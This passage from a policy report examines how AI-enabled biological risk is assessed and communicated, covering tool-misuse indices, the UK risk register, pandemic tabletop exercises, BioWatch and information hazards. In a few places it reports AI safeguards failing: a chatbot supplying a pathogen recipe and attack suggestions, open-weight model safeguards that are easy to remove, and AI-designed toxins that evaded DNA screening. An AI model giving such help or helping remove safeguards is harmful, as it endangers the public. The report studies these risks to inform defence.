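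*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, lists the index's three criteria: how much a tool's abilities could help someone cause harm, how mature the tool is, and how easily people can obtain it. Maturity matters because a prototype that rarely works is less worrying than a reliable tool with the same purpose.

The researchers assessed 57 leading tools and gave 13 of them (23%) the highest rating for potential misuse. Eight of those 13 were fully open, so anyone could download and modify them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the 23% figure in its findings on biological risk.

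The 23% figure covers only leading tools, out of more than a thousand biological AI tools in all. It is not the chance of an attack or the share of all these tools that are dangerous. The share of the top group that is open is based on so few tools that moving one into or out of the group could change it by about five percentage points.

A high score means that a tool might contribute to harm, but it doesn't show that a particular person could use the tool to cause it. Many design tools are of little use to someone who can't judge their results. If an AI agent learned to operate one of them well, the danger could increase without any change to the tool. The scores therefore need regular revision. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a project to follow up the original index.

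The published index does not name the 57 tools. This is sensible, since a public list of the most dangerous ones would help people who want to cause harm, but outsiders can't check the ratings as a result. A legislator who reads that 13 tools deserve attention can't find out whether any come from a university in their own country. RAND Europe and the Centre could share the names privately with governments and developers, who could then challenge individual ratings.

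### Placing a scenario on a grid

The British government compares very different risks on a single grid. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The register covers 95 risks and linked scenarios, including floods, power cuts, terrorist attacks and pandemics.

Officials begin with a reasonable worst-case scenario, the most severe version of an event that planners judge plausible enough to prepare for. A document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describes an earlier round of this process. Once officials had agreed on a scenario, the responsible department entered the scenario's likelihood and impact in a spreadsheet. Specialist groups, including one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, reviewed the evidence.

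For accidents and natural hazards, likelihood means the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. For attacks the period is two years, because malicious threats can change much faster. Officials estimate the likelihood of an attack by weighing the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of the target. They then score seven kinds of impact, including harm to people, economic damage and disruption to essential services, and combine the seven scores into one.

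The table shows the bands in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025). Deaths are only one factor in the impact score.

| Score | Likelihood over the period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1 to 8 |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 9 to 40 |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 41 to 200 |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 201 to 1,000 |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 |

The UK's 2026 National Risk Register scores a pandemic 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) says planners assume up to half the population could fall ill.

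Officials group biological attacks with chemical, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks on the public grid, rather than plotting them separately, and divide the group by size. In the 2025 edition, smaller and medium-sized CBRN attacks each had a likelihood of 5% to 25% over two years, with limited and moderate impacts respectively. Larger attacks had a catastrophic impact but were less likely than a pandemic.

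The range of 5% to 25% is much higher than the 0.3% a year that the median expert gave for a man-made epidemic, but it covers two years and several kinds of weapon, and is for attacks that would do far less harm than an epidemic. The UK government's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks* also notes that terrorists in Britain are more likely to use knives, vehicles or home-made explosives.

Local registers can be more specific. London's register lists a biological attack in an open urban area separately and rates the risk "very high", the same rating it gives a pandemic, a drought and a nuclear attack by a state (London Fire Brigade, *Summary of Changes to High and Very High London Risk Register*, 2025).

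AI is not on the national risk grid as a separate risk. The UK government classes it as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem that does damage gradually, rather than an emergency. *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks separately. Departments must now show how chronic risks could make emergencies worse, but the government guide's example for AI is about cyberattacks. The public grid therefore doesn't show how much AI has changed the chance of a biological attack. Officials may have estimated this in the classified version.

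### What happens in the extreme corner

Grids like this have well-known faults, and most of them are worst for rare events that could kill enormous numbers of people. Both scales are open-ended, so an event that kills 1,001 people in Britain gets the same score for deaths as one that kills 5 million, and a chance of one in 600 gets the same score for likelihood as one in 6 million. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) identifies a pandemic and a failure of the water supply as the register's most severe risks. Both are in the same square of the grid, although COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain and a water failure would be very unlikely to kill as many.

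Because the scales are open-ended, the grid can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose one event has a 20% chance of killing 1,100 people, and another has a 0.1% chance of killing 5 million. The first would cause 220 deaths on average and the second 5,000. Both score 5 for deaths, but the first scores 4 for likelihood and the second only 1, so the grid shows the first as the greater risk.

The different time periods also make attacks look less likely than accidents with the same annual risk. An event with a 2% chance each year has about a 4% chance of happening within two years, the period used for attacks, and nearly a 10% chance within five, the period used for accidents. It therefore scores 3 as an attack and 4 as an accident.

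Grouping hides more information because each CBRN group's position is the average of its scenarios' scores. If one scenario scored 5 for impact and two scored 2, the group would appear at 3. Officials group scenarios to protect sensitive information, which is reasonable, but readers can't tell whether a group with a middling score includes a catastrophic scenario.

The scores mainly reflect harm within the United Kingdom, so an outbreak that killed tens of millions of people abroad and a few thousand at home would score much the same as one that killed only the few thousand at home. Planners also exclude highly unlikely versions of each event before scoring. Officials could therefore correctly tell someone worried about the collapse of civilisation that they had considered the worst case, without that person learning that the scenario they meant had been excluded.

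Assessors can choose the wrong scenario. Before 2023, the register's pandemic scenario was an illness like influenza. Planners assumed that preparing for influenza would also help against other airborne diseases. COVID-19 showed the danger of relying heavily on one scenario, and the government now uses several when it assesses a risk.

These faults matter less for the register's main purpose, which is to help hospitals, councils and businesses prepare for emergencies. A hospital needs to plan for a surge of patients whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate, and a score of 5 is reason enough to start. But the grid is a poor guide to how a government should divide its spending between catastrophes.

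### Comparing very different hazards

RAND's 2024 assessment for the US government covers a longer period and the whole world. It compares six hazards: asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and AI. RAND concluded that the risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes have stayed roughly constant, while those that people influence appear to be growing. It treated AI largely as something that could make other catastrophes, including pandemics, more likely or more severe.

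This is more useful for AIxBio than a list that treats AI and disease separately. But a risk described as "growing" can still be small, even after years of growth. The evidence also varies greatly between hazards. Scientists can use craters and telescope surveys to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, whereas estimates of AI's contribution to a pandemic depend mostly on arguments about people and technology that have never been tested together.

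In Canada's national assessment, experts on each hazard rate its likelihood from historical data and refine the ratings in discussion, according to Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology*. This method, too, works much better for floods than for a kind of attack that has never happened.

### Rehearsing an imaginary pandemic

In a tabletop exercise, participants discuss what they would do as an imaginary crisis develops. NTI held one at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 for 14 senior figures from government, industry and research. In its scenario, an extremist group with trained scientists used AI design tools to make a virus and released it in a fictional country called Ankovia (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025, *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*).

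The exercise had three stages. In the first, set in July 2026, there were about 55,000 cases and 821 deaths in 13 countries. In the second, set a month later, there were 363,000 cases, and investigators had identified the attackers. In the third, set a year after that, there were 857 million cases and 60 million deaths. The participants then acted as an international commission of inquiry and judged how well various safeguards would work, how practical they were and how much they would hinder useful science.

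The participants agreed that existing institutions could not cope with such a threat, and none of them favoured waiting. Severance and colleagues also concluded that governments needed an official international forum for these risks. The participants disagreed about how much AI would help an attacker. Some emphasised that it could replace scientific expertise, while others emphasised that attackers would still struggle to obtain materials and tacit knowledge. One suggested that AI might help private groups more with attack than defence, but help states more with defence, because states already have the expertise to attack and could use AI to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines.

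An exercise like this can show whether officials know who is in charge, whether an institution has the powers it would need, and which decisions people would argue about. It can't show that the attack is likely, because the organisers assumed from the start that it had succeeded. Nobody had to recruit the scientists, make the virus work or avoid the police. An exercise whose scenario began a year earlier, with one team playing plotters who could fail, would at least test some of those obstacles.

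The first finding Severance and colleagues list is that the scenario was plausible. The participants included specialists in biosecurity and counterterrorism, so their opinion deserves some weight. But they gave it after following a detailed story in which the attack succeeded, and they did not estimate a probability. Two of the 14 participants worked for Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA, and another was a former president of NTI. The funder, Open Philanthropy, supports NTI's work on global catastrophic biological risks.

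The death toll is also a choice. NTI's organisers used an epidemiological model from the consulting firm Deloitte, which gave a final figure of 60,206,021. That precision comes from the computer and doesn't reflect how well anyone can predict a pandemic. NTI's February 2020 exercise ended with more than 50 million deaths, and its 2022 exercise ended with more than 120 million. Clade X, an earlier exercise by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, reached 150 million deaths within a year, according to PreventionWeb. If NTI's figures were forecasts, they would mean that the danger had more than doubled between 2020 and 2022 and then halved by 2025.

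The best-known precedent is Dark Winter, an exercise that a group of American research organisations held in June 2001. Sam Nunn, a former senator who helped found NTI that year, played the president during a simulated smallpox attack on the United States. The players soon ran short of vaccine and argued about the powers of the federal and state governments. After two weeks in the scenario, 16,000 people had fallen ill and 1,000 had died, and the organisers projected that cases could reach 3 million.

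That projection was based on each patient infecting ten others. If 3,000 people are infected at the start, the next three rounds bring 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million new cases. Most estimates from historical outbreaks are between three and six. If each patient infected four others, the same three rounds would bring 12,000, 48,000 and 192,000 new cases. This would still be a national emergency, but the last round would be about one-sixteenth the size.

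The vaccine shortage, by contrast, was real. The United States had far too little for its population, and the exercise made the consequences obvious to people who could act. By the end of 2001, after the anthrax letters, the government had ordered enough for every American. It is hard to say how much credit Dark Winter deserves, but the shortage was worth knowing about even if the exercise had greatly exaggerated both the chance of an attack and the speed of the outbreak.

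### Which decisions each method can inform

The table compares the four methods with the numerical models and surveys that try to estimate a probability directly.

| Method | A decision it can inform | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Capability review | Which new datasets or abilities should prompt an investigation | Whether anyone intends to misuse them |
| Scoring tools | Which tools officials and developers should examine first | Whether a particular person could cause harm with one |
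| Risk register | Which emergencies hospitals, councils and businesses should plan for | How much AI has changed the chance of an attack |
| Tabletop exercise | Which powers, supplies and agreements would be missing in a crisis | How likely the crisis is |
| Numerical model or survey | How much to spend on this risk compared with others | Which of several very different estimates is right |

The methods work better together. Suppose officials learn from a review that some design tools have a worrying new ability. They could use an index to find out which tools have it, and might then discover through an exercise that no agency has the authority to ask a developer to restrict one. The government could give an agency that authority without knowing the annual chance of an attack, because doing so would cost very little.

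Expensive decisions are harder to make without a probability. A finance ministry considering moving a billion pounds from flood defences to biosecurity needs some idea of how likely a man-made epidemic is. A review, an index or an exercise won't provide that, and the register's bands are too wide and combine too many kinds of attack to help. The ministry would have to go back to the forecasters, who disagree widely.

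## Why is a rare, extreme threat hard to communicate?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, experts' median estimate of the annual risk of a man-made epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people was 0.3%, which would rise to 1.5% if AI became much more capable. Such numbers have to be explained to policymakers who have ten minutes and little background in the subject, and the wording can make the same estimate sound trivial or terrifying. Policymakers may also remember earlier alarms that came to nothing, suspect that the people giving the warning profit from it, and learn that some of the evidence is secret.

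### One estimate in several forms

Every row of the table describes the same pair of estimates.

| Form | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in one year | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Years with an epidemic, out of 1,000 | 3 | 15 |
| Average gap between epidemics | 333 years | 67 years |
| Chance over ten years, at a constant rate | 3% | 14% |
| Chance of a year without an epidemic | 99.7% | 98.5% |
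| Average deaths a year, at 100,000 per epidemic | 300 | 1,500 |

An official could correctly describe the increase in annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5% as "five times likelier" or "1.2 percentage points". "Five times likelier" leaves out the starting point, so it would also describe a rise from one in a million to five in a million. "1.2 percentage points" sounds minor and doesn't show that AI would account for four-fifths of the new total. Giving both annual figures avoids these problems, though both may look too small to act on.

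One remedy is to state the chance over a longer period, which psychologists call broad bracketing. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reports experiments in which people were more willing to insure against rare losses, such as floods, when they saw the risk over many years. The effect lasted over repeated decisions. But the total has to be large enough to get people's attention. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, presenting a 1% annual risk as 10% over ten years could help, but presenting 0.1% as 1% might not be enough. The researchers suggest that insurers could use 200 years instead, which turns 0.1% a year into 18%.

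The ten-year figures for epidemics are 3% and 14%, so a decade might be long enough for people to notice the higher estimate but not the lower one. Over 50 years, the lower estimate would also reach 14%. A 50-year period would be reasonable for flood risk on a river whose behaviour changes slowly, but forecasts about AI have gone out of date within months. Even the ten-year figures need a warning that they assume a constant risk. An official who keeps lengthening the period until the audience looks worried is trying to persuade people rather than inform them.

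### Fear and indifference

When a risk frightens people, they often stop paying attention to how likely it is. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this "probability neglect". *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) cites experiments with electric shocks and arsenic, and the public reaction to the anthrax letters of 2001. In one such experiment, people wanted about the same payment to accept a painful but harmless shock whether the chance of it was 1% or 100%. In another, they would pay about the same to remove a vividly described cancer risk from drinking water even when the risk was ten times larger. An audience that has just heard a description of an engineered plague may therefore react the same way to a probability of 0.3% as to one of 1.5%.

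People can also make the opposite mistake. According to *Behavioral biases and heuristics in perceptions of COVID‐19 risks and prevention decisions*, many people treat a risk below some personal threshold as if it were zero, without considering how bad the event would be. *High impact low probability events*, a review of 109 papers by McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues (2026), found that people tend to neglect a rare disaster before it happens and overreact afterwards, when they can easily picture another one. The review cites terrorism as a risk that can attract too much attention, and pandemics before COVID-19 as one that attracted too little. A pandemic started by terrorists belongs to both categories, so it is hard to guess how a particular audience will respond.

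McMillan and colleagues recommend that officials raise awareness when the danger is high and people are relaxed, and reduce alarm when the danger is low and people are frightened. This is good advice for a flood, since engineers can estimate the danger. For man-made epidemics, forecasters disagree so widely that an official can't tell whether the public is too relaxed or too frightened.

Sunstein wants institutions that can restrain policies based on unfounded fears, but also thinks governments can use what they know about fear to draw attention to risks that deserve it. Both depend on someone first assessing the risk calmly. In a briefing, it may help to give the probability before describing the worst case, because people may not take in the probability once they are frightened.

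### What people understand by "unlikely"

Officials often prefer words to numbers, because a precise figure can seem dishonest when the evidence is weak. But people interpret the same words very differently. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public eight statements from US intelligence reports, containing phrases such as "very likely" and "unlikely". Participants gave the range of probabilities they thought the writers meant, and the researchers measured how closely it matched the range in the official guidelines.

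The average overlap was 32% when people saw only the words and 66% when the official numbers appeared in brackets after each phrase. Putting the numbers in a linked table or a pop-up box helped much less. In an earlier study of climate reports, people opened such a table only about one time in eight. Participants interpreted "unlikely" least consistently, which is a problem when describing rare events. Ministers might do better, since more than half the participants were Australian and probably few had any experience with intelligence reports, but adding the numbers takes almost no effort.

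The official US intelligence scale for describing probability doesn't extend to risks this small. Its lowest term, "almost no chance", covers probabilities from 1% to 5%. An annual risk of 0.3% is below the scale, and 1.5% counts as "almost no chance". An analyst following the rules could report a fivefold increase from 0.3% to 1.5% and leave a minister thinking there was nothing to worry about. If the same two estimates were given as risks over ten years, they would become "almost no chance" and "very unlikely".

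Organisations also define probability words differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several official scales. "Likely" means 60% to 90% for NATO, but 66% to 100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Individual experts may not follow any of these scales. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean that eight slopes in a hundred would avalanche. This is possibly because even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche is high by their standards. Similarly, a biosecurity specialist might call a 1% annual chance of a pandemic "high", and a minister might take that to mean something closer to even odds.

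The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that researchers consistently criticise the use of verbal probability terms, such as "very unlikely", without numbers. It adds that readers tend to overestimate low probabilities expressed in words. "Very unlikely" may therefore sound less reassuring to the reader than to the writer.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

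Many officials fear that people won't believe them if they admit how little they know. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found that the effect on trust depends on how they admit it. In the first of five experiments, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, some saw the figure with a numerical range, and others saw it with a sentence saying that it was somewhat uncertain and the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

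On a seven-point scale, trust in the figure averaged 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The small drop for the range could have been due to chance. Trust in the people behind the figure was almost the same with the range as without it, but fell slightly with the vague sentence. But when the researchers pooled their four online experiments, they found that a range reduced trust in the figure about a quarter as much as the vague sentence did. In a test with 1,531 readers of a live article on the BBC News website, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the unemployment rate had no measurable effect on trust.

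A warning about AI describes the future, unlike an unemployment figure. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) studied uncertainty in both present and future figures in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They first tested a COVID-19 hospitalisation rate on 10,519 people in 12 countries, then compared how 2,309 people in Britain responded to current and projected death figures. The results were similar for present and future figures. Giving a range did little harm, while an unquantified statement of uncertainty could reduce trust in both the number and its source.

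People react differently to estimates given as ranges. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25% to 49% of participants in one set of studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Kerr and colleagues also mention an experiment in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths.

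The ranges in these experiments were much narrower than those for man-made epidemics. The hospitalisation rate was about 17%, with a range of 10% to 34%, so the top was 3.4 times the bottom. In the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study, the top quarter of estimates were at least 200 times the bottom quarter. Van der Bles and colleagues found that doubling or halving a range made little difference to trust, but a 200-fold range might convince people that nobody knows anything.

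An unemployment estimate is uncertain mostly because statisticians survey only part of the population, whereas the epidemic estimate is uncertain because the evidence behind it is poor and experts disagree about what it means. Kerr and colleagues call doubts about the underlying evidence "indirect" uncertainty, and they did not test how people respond to it.

McMillan and colleagues advise officials to say "we don't know" until they have a full assessment. That is honest, but the experiments suggest it is close to the worst wording. Officials would give people more information, and probably lose less trust, by saying "we don't know, and estimates run from 0.005% to 1% a year."

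### The test tubes at the White House

In a 2023 briefing, Rocco Casagrande used a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube, holding a dozen test tubes, as a prop, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024). According to RAND, Casagrande said that the chatbot that supplied the recipe had also suggested ways to carry out an attack. RAND thinks the box sent security officials a powerful message about how rapidly AI had collapsed the barriers to making biological weapons.

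The demonstration usefully showed that the chatbot's safeguards were poor, because the chatbot was willing to help. But it could not show what a beginner could have done, or whether Casagrande could have found the same information with a search engine. It also could not show whether the recipe would work, since nobody assembled the ingredients. The officials in the room could not check any of this by looking at the tubes, so the idea that the barriers had collapsed went well beyond the evidence they had.

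One discouraging precedent is Colin Powell's presentation to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003. Powell, then US secretary of state, held up a small vial while describing the anthrax that Iraq might possess. After the invasion, American investigators found no stocks of biological weapons. The vial correctly illustrated how little anthrax it takes to cause harm, but it was not evidence that Iraq had any.

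A prop can still help get a neglected problem onto the agenda, and officials who saw the box had good reason to ask for proper tests. A fairer demonstration would have used two boxes, one put together by someone using a chatbot and the other by someone with equal training using only the internet. If the contents had been the same, the officials would have learned that the danger came more from the materials and the public literature than from AI. Uplift trials make the same comparison with many more people, but they take months, and their results are much harder to remember than a box of test tubes.

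### BioWatch and crying wolf

The United States has had an alarm for biological attacks for more than 20 years. President George W. Bush announced BioWatch in his 2003 State of the Union address, and within 80 days the Department of Homeland Security had installed air samplers in 20 large metropolitan areas. Workers collect the filters by hand and take them to a laboratory, which tests them for the DNA of a few dangerous agents. *Biosurveillance* (2015), a report by Congress's watchdog, the GAO, says the system took 12 to 36 hours to detect an agent. By then it had about 600 samplers in more than 30 areas and cost nearly $87 million a year.

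Between 2003 and 2014, BioWatch produced 149 alerts, none of which involved an attack or a threat to public health. Most were triggered by harmless relatives of the bacterium that causes tularemia, or rabbit fever, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can't be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015). A false alarm in Washington in 2005 led officials to consider closing the National Mall. Health authorities eventually disregarded such alerts, sometimes after hours of tense discussion.

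Homeland Security officials objected to the term "false positive" because the system had detected something real. Scientific American's *U.S. Bioterror Detection Program Comes Under Scrutiny* agrees that the samplers correctly found traces of natural organisms, but points out that the alerts were in effect false alarms, since they suggested an attack when there was none. The department's distinction would probably be of little help to a mayor deciding whether to evacuate a city.

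Even good equipment can produce mostly false alarms when the event it detects is very rare. BioWatch produced about 12 alerts a year. Suppose a real attack happened once a century and the system was certain to detect it. At the same rate of false alarms, only about one alert in 1,200 would be real. An official who ignored every alert would be right more than 99.9% of the time but would miss the attack. Timothy Persons, GAO's chief scientist, said the authorities needed to know that an alert was "not crying wolf", according to MPR News' *U.S. bioterrorism detection program is unreliable, report finds* (2015).

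GAO recommended that the department find out what the existing system could do before paying for upgrades. Officials said it could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but they had never set the performance requirements needed to check this. Testing was difficult because they could not release live anthrax over a city.

People who issue written warnings can say beforehand what would prove them wrong, which the US commission that predicted an attack by the end of 2013 failed to do. An analyst might give a better warning by predicting that at least a quarter of beginners using AI will succeed if researchers repeat the Active Site laboratory trial in 2027. The trial could prove that prediction wrong within a year or so, at no risk to anyone. An analyst who got several such predictions right would also earn some trust for the ones that nobody can check.

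### Prevention and the funding cycle

Successful prevention can also look like a false alarm. If a DNA supplier turns down a suspicious order and the customer gives up, the public sees nothing happen, just as it would if the customer had been harmless. After several quiet years, a politician looking for savings can reasonably ask what the money spent on prevention achieved. McMillan and colleagues observe that politicians get more credit for responding to disasters than for preparing for them.

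The White House recently went through such a cycle. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), as many as 30 people worked on biological security there by the end of Joe Biden's presidency. The team shrank quickly after Donald Trump returned to office, and at times nobody at the White House worked solely on the subject. The Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy lost all its staff, and the administration revived it only when Ebola spread in Africa in spring 2026. By August, as officials grew more worried about AI, the White House was trying to rebuild its defences against bioweapons.

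Most of this account comes from former officials who spoke anonymously and disliked the cuts. A White House official replied that the administration had been developing policy for more than a year and that a key Biden-era policy was inadequate. Spending has also changed less than staffing. The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, found that spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and then fell slightly in Trump's first year, though the administration proposed further cuts. Losing experienced staff can still do damage that a later budget increase doesn't quickly repair.

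Sudden increases also cause problems. The government rushed to install BioWatch after the anthrax letters without testing it enough, and the system's poor record then gave sceptics a reason to doubt biodefence in general. The Federation of American Scientists links such "feast-and-famine" cycles to hype about new technologies. One of its papers recommends steady work on disease surveillance and AI testing alongside any response to the latest fear.

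McMillan and colleagues would also judge preparedness by how well hospitals, laboratories and supply chains cope with disruption, whatever its cause. A health department could measure how long its laboratories take to identify an unfamiliar virus in a drill, and publish the result every year. Legislators would then have results to review even in years without a crisis. These results would not show whether screening or AI safeguards had prevented any attacks, which may be impossible to know.

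### Who gains from the alarm?

Warnings about AI and biology became much more prominent in September 2026. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) summarised a *Financial Times* report that technology companies were scrambling to reduce the threat. One safety expert feared "a 'Mythos' moment for AI and Bio", referring to the Anthropic model known for finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic disclosed its five cases the same month, and there were also broader warnings about human extinction. In *War on the Rocks*, the virologist Jason Kaelber wrote that people had received insiders' warnings as everything from "prescient humility to a hoax or marketing stunt".

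In a newsletter that Portside republished, the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asked whether the talk of doom was a ploy to make AI look powerful before a company went public, or a distraction from complaints about the industry's wealth and use of natural resources. She didn't know, and thought the truth was probably somewhere in the middle.

It is reasonable to be suspicious when an AI company warns about its own product. A company that says its product could help someone start a pandemic is also telling investors that the product is extremely capable. A large company might also be able to afford to comply with strict rules more easily than a small competitor. Companies choose which incidents to disclose, and the public has only Anthropic's account of what its users were doing.

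Kaelber replies that governments should take the threat seriously whatever the companies' motives, because researchers have already grown AI-designed viruses in the laboratory. Outside scientists can examine that work. Some of the industry's behaviour also makes little sense as marketing. Anthropic's biology filters annoyed paying customers, and the company said its five cases were not evidence of an imminent threat. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, partly funded the trial in which chatbots gave beginners no measurable help.

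People outside the AI companies are worried too. In a Philadelphia Inquirer article, David Relman, a Stanford professor of medicine who worked on pandemic response in the Biden White House, said he was "getting very frustrated". Crystal Grant, of the Council on Strategic Risks, said in the same article that the "ultimate fears are a ways out" and that there was still time to prepare. The two differ more in tone than in substance.

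A company can believe a warning it profits from, and its interest doesn't make the warning false. That interest is still a good reason to check the company's claims, starting with those no outsider has confirmed. Officials can make checking easier by stating who paid for each piece of evidence and which parts someone independent has reproduced.

Warnings also change as people repeat them. Jetelina's newsletter was more careful than most, with separate sections on what experts know and what they don't. Yet it cited Anthropic's cases as proof that people were "already trying to use AI to do harm", which Anthropic had not claimed. It also opened with one researcher's estimate that AI in general has a more than 10% chance of causing human extinction. A reader who finds that figure absurd may dismiss the more modest claims about biology too, so a briefing should present the two separately.

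### Evidence that nobody can publish

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described information hazards, the risks of spreading information that could cause harm, in *Information Hazards* (2011). The information can be specific, such as the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus, or a general idea that someone could develop. Bostrom also notes that drawing attention to a fact can be dangerous even if it is already public, because an attacker may not know which of many published facts matter. Warnings can draw attention in the same way, as al-Qaeda's interest in anthrax suggests.

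Gregory Lewis and colleagues applied the idea to biology in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019), arguing that existing security measures deal poorly with dangerous information. They wanted scientists to consider the hazard before starting an experiment, ask how much the results would help well-meaning and malicious people, and publish in whatever way gives the well-meaning the greatest advantage.

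AI makes this harder. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a model could memorise a dangerous method from a published paper and repeat it to anyone who asks. Large public collections of genetic data are invaluable to researchers but could also be used to train a harmful model. One country's restrictions may achieve little if the same data are available elsewhere. Legal bans also have a mixed record. Semafor recalled in 2023 that Congress in the late 1990s had outlawed sharing bomb-making instructions in some circumstances, apparently without much effect.

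The strongest evidence is often the kind that responsible people withhold. The best proof that a chatbot can help with a weapon would be its answer, which nobody should publish. Righetti's report and the index of biological AI tools both leave out details for this reason, and intelligence about failed plots is usually classified. Readers therefore can't check the evidence that matters most. People with a weak argument can also claim that their evidence must stay secret, so it is not unreasonable for a sceptic to discount secret evidence.

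Participants at the Federation's 2025 meeting suggested publishing safety test findings while sharing sensitive details with selected people through protected channels. Researchers at Microsoft did something similar in October 2025. They had used AI to design digital versions of toxins that software for screening DNA orders failed to detect, and worked with others to improve the software before publishing. Their paper in *Science* described the problem and the fix, but anyone who wants the sensitive data has to apply to a non-profit that checks who they are and why they need it.

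This lets the public learn that a weakness existed without showing everyone how to exploit it. But it works only if qualified people are available to receive the details. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the small group that covered biosecurity at the White House after the cuts included a junior fellow without a security clearance and two CIA employees with little expertise in the field. Another danger is that the organisers will share the details only with people who already agree with them.

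Letting a few well-informed sceptics read the withheld material and publish their verdict would help. JASON, the scientific group that advises the US government, already has members with security clearances. A group like it could state publicly whether the material supports the conclusion, even if it could not say why. The public would still have to trust somebody, but not only the people who issued the warning.

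### A model briefing

The following paragraph shows how an official might present the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study to a minister. It avoids words such as "unlikely" and keeps the forecast separate from the evidence about AI.

A group of 77 forecasters estimated the chance that people, with or without AI, will cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage, whether by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of them said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more. These are judgements, because no deliberate epidemic of this size has happened. In the largest laboratory trial, run in 2025, chatbots gave beginners no measurable help, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of their success rate. After seeing that result, the forecasters who replied lowered their median estimate to 0.2%.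 Sceptics say the difficulty of getting materials and practical skill still stops almost everyone. Others reply that the trial tested old models and did not cover experts. If a new trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, the median estimate would be 0.7%.

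## Which policies follow from which framing?

Policymakers who accept the same risk estimates may still choose different policies, depending on which threat worries them most. If the likely attacker is a beginner with a chatbot, the obvious remedies are safeguards on AI models and checks on the materials a beginner would have to buy. These would do little to stop a government laboratory. Policymakers more worried about states and skilled teams would try to control the best biological design tools and the data that train them, and to deter attacks. Those who think a natural pandemic is as likely as a deliberate one would fund surveillance, vaccines and treatments. Sceptics would ask how much all these measures would hinder ordinary biologists.

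Open-weight models leave a large gap in model safeguards, even against beginners. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra says her team found that open-weight models were about as capable as the leading closed ones, and that their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove. This is one reason people who worry about novices now focus on physical materials, which can't be downloaded as these models can.

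To deter states, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, combines prevention with early detection, a strong response and attribution (working out who carried out an attack). A government may decide against an attack if it expects the damage to be limited and the evidence to lead back to it. Deterrence is much less likely to work on a cult that wants to kill indiscriminately, and it can't prevent an accident.

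Supporters of preparedness say it also needs AI. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) calls for at least as much attention to AI's uses in defence as to its dangers. In July 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private panel, added AI to its list of technology priorities. *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) recommends spending on AI-enabled disease surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures.

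A proposal to keep tamper-proof records of how scientists use design tools shows the sceptics' worry about burdens most clearly. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) found that the technology was ready. The bigger obstacles were that the work would fall unevenly on researchers and that few institutions had the staff to read the records and act on them.

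### How DNA screening became a government requirement

In DNA synthesis screening, companies that make synthetic DNA check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. Software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, staff investigate the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

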